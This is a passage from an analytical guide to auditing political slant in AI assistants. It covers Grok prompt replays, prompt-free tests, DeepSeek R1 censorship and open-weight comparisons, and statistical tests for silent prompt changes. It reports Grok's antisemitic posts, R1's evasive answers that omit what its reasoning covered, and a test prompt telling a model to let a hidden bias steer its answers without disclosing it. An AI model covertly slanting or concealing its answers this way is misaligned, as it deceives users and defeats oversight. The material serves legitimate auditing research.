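According to heise online, the answers became more conservative from May on, except that an initial update just after the antisemitic posts moved them significantly to the left. That shift reversed days later. The timing fits xAI's deletion of the "politically incorrect" line on the night of 8 July. If the deletion was that update, it is close to an ablation, because other recent additions to the prompt remained in place. The line would then have affected ordinary political answers, even though it was probably not enough to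 make Grok praise Hitler.

The effects of the other edits are harder to trace to individual lines. On 6 July xAI added several lines and apparently removed others, so the new answer about political violence can only be attributed to the edit as a whole.

Judging by the question about violence, replay also may not have fully reproduced the public bot. With the 16 May prompt, the replayed Grok would not choose a side, but in June the bot on X told a user that right-wing political violence had been more common and tended to be deadlier. The user may have worded the question differently, xAI may have edited the prompt in the meantime, or the bot may have found its answer by searching or run on a different model. Researchers who use replay to explain a public shift should first check whether the replayed answers match some real ones from the same dates.

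### Testing the model without a prompt

The Times also put its questions to a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without the instructions used for Grok on X. The Decoder calls this version "Unprompted Grok". Unprompted Grok's answers were much more neutral than the public version's and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

This was a *prompt-free call*, an API request to which the tester adds no system prompt. It requires the fewest resources of the tests in this history and no archive of old prompts. It shows whether a slant appears without the developer's published instructions. Testers can also combine it with replay to measure a prompt's effect in two different ways.

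Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores −5 with no prompt, −10 with the May prompt and +15 with the July prompt, where negative scores are to the left. The edits between May and July moved the score by 25 points, which is their contribution to the shift users saw. The July prompt as a whole moved it 20 points from the no-prompt score, which is how much the slant would change if xAI dropped the prompt. "The effect of the prompt" could mean either figure, so testers need to state their baseline.

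A call made without a system prompt may still send the model more than the question. Besides xAI's published API prefix, researchers later found invisible extra instructions in some Grok requests, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). Developers also train models to respond in certain ways when no system prompt is present, so those responses are as much a product of training as any others and don't reveal the model's "real" opinions.

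A model tested without a system prompt can also appear neutral on average because it presents both sides, declines to choose, or takes left-wing positions on some questions and right-wing ones on others. Its average score is therefore more informative alongside the number of refusals and the spread of the answers.

The Decoder concludes that the slant of public Grok came from deliberate editorial choices aimed at the audience on X. There is good evidence for this in the API model, whose answers were slanted with the X instructions and much less so without them. Applying this to the bot on X also requires assuming that it ran on the same or very similar weights.

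Ordinary users could not make this comparison. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how people view system prompts, reproduces a week of xAI's edits to the prompt for its "Ask Grok" feature. It warns that users may mistake the effects of such instructions for traits of the model itself. Testers who call the API without a prompt can make the opposite mistake by reporting the result as the product's politics.

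### Where the Times test fits in the four-cell table

The Times filled one row of the four-cell table with a single model's answers under several prompts.

| | No prompt | 16 May prompt | 11 July prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model in the API** | tested | tested | tested |
| **Model behind X in May** | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| **Model behind X in July** | not tested | not tested | not tested |

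If all three rows refer to the same weights, the Times measured the full effect of the published prompts, and retraining explains none of the difference between the rows. But xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, between the 6 July and 11 July prompts, so users who switched to it got new weights and new instructions at almost the same time. A test of one model can't show how much the new weights contributed to the change those users noticed, or whether Grok 3 and Grok 4 responded equally strongly to the same edit.

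Outsiders could have filled much of the gap, since xAI offered both Grok 3 and Grok 4 through its API. Testing each model with five dated prompts and then with no prompt gives 12 combinations. Asking the 41 questions ten times in each takes 4,920 requests. In a test described below, the software company Promptfoo paid about $280 for 10,000 short answers from four models, or 2.8 cents per answer. At that rate, the full comparison would cost about $140. Grok's long system prompts would raise the price, but a newspaper or university could still afford it. The comparison would still not show which model ran the reply bot on a given day.

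The replay also did not show how live search affected Grok's answers. Public Grok could read posts on X and web pages before answering, while an API call without search relies on what the model learned in training. Some of the July instructions covered how to treat media sources. Without search results, those instructions can affect only how the model treats what it has already learned. They could have a larger effect in the public product, where they might change which pages Grok relies on.

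To measure this, a tester would run each prompt once with search off and once with search on. Even then, the searches would return today's web, not the pages the assistant would have found when the prompt was in use. A model given a prompt from May would read posts from September, including posts about the earlier Grok scandals.

In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the think tank Brookings tested the product itself, giving the paid version of Grok and six other chatbots the Political Compass and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. Brookings opened a new chat for each question, collected three answers and used the most common one. Grok had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass compared with David Rozado's 2024 results, but it came out as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew quiz, a group on the left of Pew's scale.

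This test includes everything a user would encounter, but xAI had changed the model, the prompt and other parts of the product since 2024, so it measures only the total shift. Brookings still considers fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) the most likely cause. It cites a Grok answer that called misinformation the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok named low fertility rates instead.

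A change this fast is better evidence of a prompt edit than of fine-tuning, as it was with the South Africa replies in May. Brookings also cites the Times analysis in support, describing it as a comparison between the versions of Grok released in May and July. Those "versions" were different prompts applied through the API, so the analysis is evidence that instructions can shift Grok's answers, but it can't support a claim about retraining.

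### The Stanford study: how Americans saw Grok's answers

Other tests from 2025 seem to contradict the Times. The largest, by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, asked ordinary Americans to judge the models' answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 respondents, covering 24 models and 30 political topics, including the death penalty, school vouchers, transgender rights and tariffs.

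Respondents saw unlabeled answers from different models side by side. They said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and the direction of any bias. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports an average slant of −0.17 for OpenAI's o3, where negative numbers mean a slant towards the Democrats. Respondents saw a Democratic slant on 27 of its 30 topics and none on the other three. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, with no perceived slant on 21 topics.

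*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's, and that Republicans and Democrats agreed on that ranking. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which were rated the least slanted. If this is right, the finding that unprompted Grok resembled "ChatGPT or Gemini" is less precise than it sounds, since those two are at opposite ends of the Stanford ranking.

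The study can't conflict with the Times on the effect of the July prompts, because its results were public on 8 May 2025, before xAI had written those prompts or published any others. The researchers told Fox Business that they measured the "default slant of models in practice". Fox Business lists the Gemini model as gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, the kind of name programmers use in an API, so the default answers probably came from calls with no system prompt, or nearly none.

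In another part of the study, the researchers did add an instruction to be neutral. Respondents, especially Republicans, then saw less slant in the answers. This supports the Times's finding that instructions alone can change how political an answer appears. The neutral answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance", so some of the change came from added hedging. Harrison quotes a Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty, that there was no consensus and the states remained divided.

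A later round of the study is harder to reconcile with the Times. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that his team repeated the survey with the main models available by late summer 2025, and Americans rated Grok the most left-slanted. xAI had made its July edits by then. Hall says the team tested each model's default answers on contentious topics, without leading questions, but he doesn't say whether Grok had xAI's consumer prompt.

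If Grok did not have the consumer prompt in the Stanford study, the result describes the bare model that xAI offered to programmers and doesn't contradict the Times's finding about the prompts. The two tests would disagree only about how neutral that model was. If Grok did have the prompt, the disagreement would be more serious, because the published instructions would have moved many answers to the right in the Times test while Americans still saw the product as further left than any competitor. Both could be true only if Grok had started far to the left or the prompt had little effect on the Stanford topics.

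Perceived slant also differs from a position on a questionnaire. Hall acknowledges that a factual answer may seem biased to someone who disputes the facts. Perceived slant is still worth measuring for an assistant with millions of American users, but a tester should not place it on the same scale as the NORC results.

### Promptfoo's API test of Grok 4

Shortly after Grok 4's launch, Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models, used its own tool to test the political positions of Grok 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes 2,500 political statements, most of them generated by a language model. Promptfoo has a commercial interest in showing what its tool can do, but it published the questions, settings and answers, so others can check the work.

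The published configuration contains no xAI system prompt. Each request told the model it was answering a political opinion survey and asked for one sentence of agreement or disagreement. It also told the model to take a definite stance and "not hedge, equivocate, or claim neutrality". An AI judge rated each answer from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing), with 0.5 as the centre.

| Model | Average score | Answers rated extreme |
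|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.745 | 30.8% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0.718 | 57.8% |
| **Grok 4** | 0.655 | 67.9% |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 0.646 | 38.7% |

Grok 4 was left of centre, though less so than the OpenAI and Google models. Its difference from Claude, 0.009, is too small to mean anything, because the standard error is about 0.01, given 2,500 questions and a standard deviation of 0.41 in Grok's scores.

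Grok's answers varied widely around the average. It strongly agreed both that free-market capitalism is the best way to lift people out of poverty and that the national minimum wage should rise to $15. Screenshots selected from the same set of answers could easily make Grok look right-wing or left-wing. But Promptfoo counts every score up to 0.17 or from 0.83 upward as extreme, which covers four of the scale's seven points, including the ordinary "left-wing" and "right-wing" ratings. Promptfoo also concedes that forcing a definite stance may have produced some of these answers. Chalkidis, who later tested Grok 4.3, found that stock-sentence prompts like Promptfoo's tended to produce more polarised answers than prompts written to resemble real users' questions.

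The choice of judge matters less for the main result. When Promptfoo had all four models rate all the answers, every judge put Grok on the left, with its average ranging from 0.628 with Claude as the judge to 0.685 with GPT-4.1. But AI judges can share a bias, and Hall reports that their ratings often differ from those of Americans reading the same text.

Two of Promptfoo's interpretations go beyond its data. It suggests that xAI's "politically incorrect" instruction backfired and made Grok take extreme positions in every direction. The test did not include that instruction, so it can't show what the instruction did. Promptfoo also says Grok was unusually critical of Musk's companies, because its score fell to 0.514 on questions about them. But a lower score on this scale means a more right-wing answer, so defending the companies against regulation could lower it as easily as criticising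 them could.

Promptfoo's results suggest a possible reason why some social answers in the Times analysis moved left after xAI told Grok to be less cautious. The new instructions may have reduced hedging and exposed liberal positions on abortion and discrimination that Grok had already learned in training. This does not explain why the economic answers moved right, because Grok 4's answers supported wealth taxes and a higher minimum wage when it was tested without xAI's prompt. The Times and Promptfoo may also have tested different models.

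### Do the findings conflict?

The following table shows what each test asked Grok to answer with.

| Test | System prompt | Grok's result |
|---|---|---|
| **Times, replay** | xAI's prompts from May to July | more than half of answers moved right, about a third left |
| **Times, prompt-free** | none | much more neutral than on X |
| **Stanford, May 2025** | default answers, before the July prompts existed | second most left-leaning company |
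| **Stanford, late summer 2025** | default answers, prompt unspecified | most left-leaning model |
| **Promptfoo** | none | left of centre |
| **Brookings** | whatever the paid product used | right of its 2024 result on one quiz, on the left in another |

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the Times measured how far Grok's answers had moved since May, while Stanford and Promptfoo measured where the answers stood relative to what respondents or judges considered neutral. A score that goes from −30 to −10 has moved 20 points to the right but is still on the left, so Grok can have moved right and still lean left.

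The mix of questions can even reverse the direction of a shift. Suppose a prompt edit moves economic answers 20 points to the right and social answers 10 points to the left. In a questionnaire that is 70% economic and 30% social, the average moves 11 points to the right. If the proportions are swapped, it moves 1 point to the left. The Times analysis found opposing movements in Grok's answers, so this problem could affect any single score reported for Grok.

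Grok's position relative to its competitors also looked different in results from a year later. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people evaluated AI answers to 200 prompts taken from Reddit users. Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok, whose lean varied by issue. Stanford's respondents had put Grok among the most left-leaning models in 2025. xAI may have changed the model in between, but the two studies also used different prompts and had people judge the answers in different ways.

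The late-summer Stanford result remains the hardest to reconcile with the Times analysis, and a small experiment could help explain it. A tester would ask one Grok model the 30 Stanford questions several times, both with no system prompt and with the 11 July prompt, and show both sets of answers to a new group of Americans. If the group saw the prompted answers as less left-wing but still left of centre, the two findings would be compatible. If the group saw no difference, the rightward movement in the Times test would probably depend on the NORC questions or on how the Times scored the answers.

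## Open-weight twins as a check on hosted assistants, from DeepSeek-R1 to 2026

A prompt-free call leaves out the published instructions, but it still runs on the developer's servers, where hidden text or a filter can change the answer. If the developer also publishes the weights, a tester can run the model elsewhere. An *open-weight twin* is a downloadable model with the same weights as a hosted assistant, or closely related ones. Testers compare the two to find out how much of a political slant comes from the weights and how much from the hosted product.

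*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that a filter on the developer's servers affects only the developer's own service, while a restriction in the weights is present wherever the weights are used, including in products that other companies build on them.

### The method step by step

1. Download the weights and record the exact version.
2. Run them with no system prompt, and ask each political question several times.
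3. Add the developer's published system prompt and ask again.
4. Put the same questions to the hosted product in the same language, with web search off if possible.
5. Attribute any remaining difference to the rest of the product, such as filters, hidden text or memory.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the open-weight model refuses or evades 60 without a system prompt and 65 with the published one, while the hosted app refuses or evades 90. The prompt then accounts for 5 of the additional refusals or evasions, and the rest of the product accounts for the other 25.

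The filter can block more than those 25 questions. For example, it might block 70, including 45 that the model would have evaded anyway. Switching the filter off would then give users 25 more answers, but if the developer kept the filter and retrained the model to answer everything, all 70 questions would stay blocked. The tester sees only the 25 because the app hides what the model would have said to a blocked question.

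A local copy also stays the same as long as the tester keeps the file. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) notes that a hosted model can change without a change of name. If an app's answers shift and the developer then publishes new weights that give the same new answers when run outside the app, retraining probably caused the shift.

### What DeepSeek's app and API blocked

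DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 as both a free app and downloadable weights. Users quickly found that the app avoided certain subjects. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* reproduces a flat refusal to answer a question about 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

Some of this came from outside the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that monitor questions and answers, and interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects such as Taiwan's status. Digital Trends saw the app begin an answer and then erase it. An erased answer is good evidence of a filter, because a model cannot remove words already on the user's screen.

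DeepSeek's own API had filters too. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara used the API in February and March 2025 to ask R1 to comment in Chinese on each of 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. Four requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned nothing. In 72 other cases, R1's visible reasoning dealt with the topic, but its final answer contained none of the topic's key words. None of this happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the Maui wildfires.

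The 12 errors and blanks probably came from a filter. The 72 evasive answers are harder to explain. R1 may have learned in training to omit from its answers what it had just reasoned about, or DeepSeek may have altered the text between the reasoning and the answer. Qiu and colleagues found nothing in DeepSeek's technical report about whether it applied a filter at that point. Running the same topics on downloaded weights would show which explanation is right.

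### What the weights still refused or slanted

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested the released model on 2,880 questions written by GPT-4.1, 30 on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86. Even on the Great Leap Forward, one of the least censored subjects, it censored 67% of the questions.

"Censored" here covers both outright refusals and stock replies that praised China without addressing the question. The stock replies were far more common. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. In a larger collection of 10,030 English prompts, all chosen because R1 censored them, 97.3% of the replies were of this stock kind, so a tester who counted only refusals would have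 missed nearly all the censorship.

So the weights alone produce a strong slant. Qiu and colleagues found much less censorship through the API, even though it added DeepSeek's filters on top of the weights. Their scoring probably explains most of the gap. They counted an answer as evasive only if it dropped every key word, so a party-line answer that repeated the topic's name would not have counted. The two studies also used different questions, so subtracting one rate from the other would not give the effect of the filters.

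DeepSeek also had not published its app's system prompt, so nobody could carry out step 3 for R1. The difference between R1's weights and the app therefore combines the effects of the filters with those of any hidden instructions.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B shows nearly the opposite pattern. Naseh and colleagues gave the downloaded model the same 10,030 prompts, and it clearly refused only 13. They found the model much stricter on Alibaba's web chat. They give no refusal rate for the web version, but the direction is clear enough to attribute most of QwQ's censorship to the hosted product.

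Filters and trained restrictions also seem to have different triggers. R1 showed no sign of censorship when Naseh and colleagues had it summarise or translate 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet, so its restrictions apparently depended on someone asking a direct question. DeepSeek's API blocked even harmless requests if they contained sensitive words. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that R1 and two later DeepSeek models failed on the same five financial questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The API returned the "Content Exists Risk" error each time. If an assistant fails on a question about revenue because of a name in an attached document, a filter is the first thing to suspect.

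### Why the laptop tests misled people

Many early reports compared the app with a "local R1" on a laptop. Fortune (2025) ran an eight-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro, and it answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. It also gave information about Xi, though it would not say whether he had done anything bad. These answers seemed to show that the censorship was only in the app.

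The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and does not fit on a laptop. Fortune ran a *distilled* model instead, a small Llama or Qwen model trained by DeepSeek on R1's answers. Naseh and colleagues gave their 10,030 prompts to six of these distilled models and found censorship in 0.15% to 0.30% of cases. DeepSeek had transferred R1's reasoning ability to the small models but very little of its censorship. Someone who ran the full model through a US provider told Digital Trends that the censorship was part of the model itself, which is consistent with the later measurements.

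### R1 1776: what changed after outside retraining

In February 2025 the US search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a retrained version of R1. Its model card says the aim was to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship while keeping R1's reasoning ability. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 multilingual prompts on them for the retraining. According to eWeek, when asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 discussed the risk of Chinese export bans.

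Naseh and colleagues found no censored answers from R1 1776 on any of their 10,030 prompts. They had chosen only prompts that drew censored answers from R1, so its rate on that set was 100% by design, but its rates on the balanced set were nearly as high. Retraining the weights removed the behaviour, which supports the view that the weights had caused it.

The training Perplexity used to remove R1's refusals also added errors to R1 1776. On 600 of the prompts, Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers with full answers they had managed to get from the original R1. Two OpenAI models judged the answers for accuracy and preferred the original's in 58% and 62.5% of cases. For example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. A difference between R1 and R1 1776 therefore reflects the choices of both DeepSeek and Perplexity.

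The retraining was also fragile. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 at full precision and in a compressed form that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. The compressed version refused 10 groups of politically sensitive topics, and the full-precision version refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the compressed model repeated R1's refusal almost word for word.

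A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company's API had been serving the compressed version, although Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues also used Perplexity's API and found no censorship, perhaps because they tested it after the fix or used the larger model. Anyone monitoring the API in early April could have seen its political answers shift without any new training or prompt edit.

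### Confounds in the comparison

*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing language models, warns that some hosting companies serve compressed weights without saying so. A tester who rents access to an open-weight twin from such a host may be measuring the effects of compression.

A downloaded model expects its input in a fixed format, called a *chat template*, with markers that show where each message starts and ends. The model may behave differently if the tester uses the wrong template. This could matter a good deal for R1, because its censored answers came with an empty reasoning section, and a template that handles that section differently might change how often R1 answers.

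Some templates insert a system prompt if the tester supplies none, so a run meant to be prompt-free may still contain one. Testers can easily check by printing the full text that reaches the model. Leaving out system prompts can also make a comparison unfair. The French site at first ran open models without system prompts while the closed models had their usual instructions, and one open model needed a custom prompt to perform comparably.

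Sampling settings should match across a comparison. Qiu and colleagues ran R1 at a temperature of 1.3, while Naseh and colleagues ran the distilled models at 0.6. But these settings don't explain every gap between an app and an API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared how much models flatter users in personal conflicts through each. Setting the API's temperature to 0 left the conclusion unchanged in all 12 comparisons. The study tested only hosted models and was not about politics.

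*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese. A tester who questions the app in Chinese and its open-weight twin in English may therefore mistake an effect of language for a filter in the app.

**The host's own filters.** The route to a model can matter even when the same company runs it. The study of financial questions also tested Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's API refused 20 of the study's questions as "high risk", including six about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. When the researchers sent the same 20 requests through an intermediary that forwarded them to Moonshot, Kimi answered all of them. Naseh and colleagues tested another DeepSeek model, V3, through Microsoft's Azure service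 and found censorship in responses to 13.4% of their prompts. That figure could include the effect of any filter Microsoft applied.

Error messages sometimes make it possible to roughly separate the effect of a provider's filter from that of the model without an open-weight twin. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that Kimi K3 complied with requests involving criticism of China 64 percentage points less often than with harmless ones. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 critical requests, or 27.5%, before the model could answer. Even if K3 would have complied with all of them, the filter would explain only 27.5 of the 64 points. Most of the gap must come from something else, probably the model's own refusals.

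These confounds may also explain a conflict between two papers on the distilled 70-billion-parameter R1. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of their prompts, while Rager and colleagues found that the model refused requests on a broad range of Chinese political topics. Rager and colleagues searched for refusals and had the model write its own test requests, so a higher rate was likely. But the gap is so wide that the template, the settings or the precision of the weights may also have contributed.

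### Three grades of twin

How much a twin can prove depends on how closely it is related to the hosted model.

| Grade | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical weights** | R1 and DeepSeek's app in early 2025 | which answers come from the weights and which the product changes |
| **Older version** | Grok 2.5 for today's Grok | how the earlier weights respond to old and new prompts |
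| **Sibling** | Gemma for Gemini, gpt-oss for ChatGPT | a hypothesis about the hosted model, to test by other means |

Even when a developer says its product runs the published weights, the tester has to take the developer's word for it. The open-weight twin may also come out after the product. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. Before the weights were available, nobody outside the company could have compared the two, and an early shift in the product could be checked later only if someone had saved its answers.

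An older version can mislead because developers change a model's politics between releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared R1 with R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update, and rated the update the most censored Chinese model it had tested. In Chinese, R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points. A tester who used January's R1 as a twin for the updated app would have attributed to the app some changes that came from the new weights.

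However, a tester needs an older version to fill the four-cell table. Anyone who saved both versions of R1 can still run them, and so can always fill the cell that pairs the old weights with the new prompt. CAISI's comparison is also one of the few cases in which outsiders could attribute a political change to retraining, because they could run both sets of weights outside the product.

CAISI's results also show why comparisons have to use the same language. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as R1-0528 in Chinese but only 7% in English. For DeepSeek's V3.1, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for US models. It adds that the weights ran locally, which rules out DeepSeek's filters as the cause. CAISI has a national interest in the outcome, and its announcement of the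 DeepSeek results quotes the commerce secretary on American dominance. Its choice of talking points therefore deserves scrutiny, though this matters less for comparing two versions of one Chinese model.

Siblings are the weakest grade, and they are all that outsiders have for several of the most popular assistants. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the four highest-ranked models on a leading index in September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the gpt-oss models, but it trained gpt-oss on text with a focus on science, mathematics and coding, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. CAISI scored gpt-oss at 71.2% and GPT-5 at 86.9% on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. The gap shows that they are different models, though not that their politics differ. The same caution applies to Google's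 open Gemma models, which Timoneda used to represent Google in a 2026 audit.

The distilled versions of R1 show that related models can behave very differently. They shared R1's name and were trained on its answers, yet they censored fewer than 1 in 300 of the prompts that R1 always censored. Before using Gemma to explain a shift in Gemini, a tester should put the same questions to both, with no system prompt, and show that their answers agree.

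If there is no twin, the closest substitute is to compare the app with the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) did this by having models rate the validity of a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but the web version mostly answered 0. Gemini 3 Pro instead rated the claim higher on the web, at 35.7, than through the API, at 15.0. Something in each product changed the answers, but without the weights an outsider can't tell whether it was a prompt, a filter or a different model under the same name.

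### Grok's released weights

xAI has published weights for two versions of Grok, both too early to serve as an identical twin in the 2025 episodes.

| Weights | Release | Grok model in use by then |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok-1** | March 2024 | Grok-1, on X since November 2023 |
| **Grok 2.5** | August 2025 | Grok 4, launched in July 2025 |
| **Grok 3** | promised for about February 2026 | Grok 4.1, launched in November 2025 |

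Grok-1 was only about four months behind the product, but TechEBlog's *xAI Grok 2.5 Open-Source Model Hugging Face* notes that xAI released it as a base model. It lacked the later training that shapes political answers, so it was not a copy of the assistant people used on X.

Grok 2.5 is a finished assistant model. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* describes it as xAI's top model of 2024 and says the licence allows free use for research. When xAI released it openly, Grok 3 had been out for six months and Grok 4 for six weeks. European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists no base weights for it. Outsiders therefore have only the base version of Grok-1 and only the finished version of Grok 2.5, so they cannot measure how xAI's later training changed the politics of either model.

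Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* gives the download size as about 500 GB and the minimum hardware for running the model as eight graphics processors with 40 GB of memory each. Those processors hold 320 GB in total, so a tester with only the minimum hardware would have to compress the weights, with the risk that Rager and colleagues found in R1 1776.

No published study appears to have used Grok's weights to test a political shift. One useful experiment would be to run Grok 2.5 with xAI's system prompts from May and July 2025 and compare its answers. If the July prompt shifted Grok 2.5's answers about as far as it shifted the newer model's in the New York Times test, the prompt's effect would not depend much on the newer weights. The experiment could not show how much xAI's retraining between Grok 2.5 and Grok 4 contributed to the shift on X.

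Grok 3 would be a much better twin. xAI offered it throughout the period of the May and July failures, and its prompts from those months are public. With the weights, a tester could run those prompts on reconstructed threads from 8 July, without any filter xAI has added since. In August 2025 Musk said xAI would open source Grok 3 in about six months, and TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that he answered "Yes" when someone asked again in February. xAI does not appear to have released the weights yet, so outsiders can test Grok 3 only through whatever access the company chooses to sell.

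## Statistical tests for silent changes to a prompt or a model

Most outsiders have neither the weights nor the full prompt of the assistant they are studying, but they can ask it the same questions on two dates and test whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. The *null hypothesis* is usually that nothing has changed. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Testers often report a change when the p-value is below 5%, which gives a false alarm in about one of every 20 comparisons of an unchanged assistant. The *power* of a test is the share of real changes it detects.

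### A permutation test by hand

Most of the methods below compute p-values by shuffling answers between the two dates being compared. In an invented example, a tester asks an assistant one question about taxes four times in May and four times in June, and scores each answer from −100 (left) to +100 (right).

| | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| **May** | −30, −26, −22, −10 | −22 |
| **June** | −14, −6, 0, +12 | −2 |

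The mean moved 20 points to the right. If nothing changed between the two dates, the labels "May" and "June" are arbitrary, and all 70 ways of dividing the eight scores into two groups of four were equally likely. The tester calculates the difference in means for each division. Only one division, which swaps the −10 and the −14, gives a larger move to the right, at 22 points. The mirror images of these two divisions give equally large moves to the left. So 4 of the 70 divisions produce a difference of at least 20 points in either direction, for a p-value of 5.7%.

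That p-value is slightly too high for an alarm, although a 20-point shift looks large. If the tester had predicted a move to the right before collecting the answers, only two divisions would count and the p-value would be 2.9%. Choosing the direction after seeing the scores would double the rate of false alarms.

Eight answers from each of two dates can be split into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways, so programs usually try a random selection of these splits. If there are several questions, the program shuffles answers only within each question, because answers about taxes and abortion differ for reasons unrelated to the date.

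### "Don't Change My View": comparing political answers

In the example, someone had to score every answer. Kröger and Barkett instead compare the texts directly in *Don't Change My View* (2025), using Prompt Detective, a test that Levin and colleagues designed for a different purpose in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025).

An embedding model, separate from the assistant, converts each answer into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester averages the lists for each date and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The tester then repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the two dates and recalculates the similarity. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the similarity is at or below the observed value.

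Each topic needs its own test. A tester writes a few questions about the topic, records a first batch of answers as the baseline, and compares later batches with it. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five questions for each experiment, for example on the role of government in addressing economic inequality. They do not say how many times they asked each question.

The study simulated prompt changes. Each comparison used one batch of answers collected with a neutral system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and a second collected with a biased version. In the religious experiment, the biased version added one of 20 worldviews, including Catholicism, atheism and Satanism. In the political experiment, it added sympathy for one of 20 controversies or conspiracy theories, such as Pizzagate, and told the model to let this influence its answers without mentioning it. The questions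 didn't mention the controversy or theory either. Some comparisons used the same prompt for both batches, to measure false alarms.

A third experiment used the long system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4. Kröger and Barkett wrote one modified version with a conservative Christian slant and ran 50 comparisons.

| Experiment | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Religious** | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
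| | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| **Political** | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| **Grok 4's prompt** | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Across all seven rows, the test detected 444 of 454 changes (98%) and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons (2.6%), which is consistent with the 5% threshold.

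The perfect score for Grok 4 is weaker evidence than it looks. All 37 detections involved the same modified prompt, so they show only that the test can reliably detect that one edit. The edit was also heavy. It told Grok to prioritise answers that align with "traditional values" and "Judeo-Christian ethics", and it added similar phrases to the lines on political questions, Grok's identity and the choice of sources. Some of xAI's real edits changed a single line. By then the public repository contained several real before-and-after pairs, and the deletion of the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July would have been a harder and more relevant test. Thirteen controls are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still produce no false alarms in 13 comparisons about 5% of the time.

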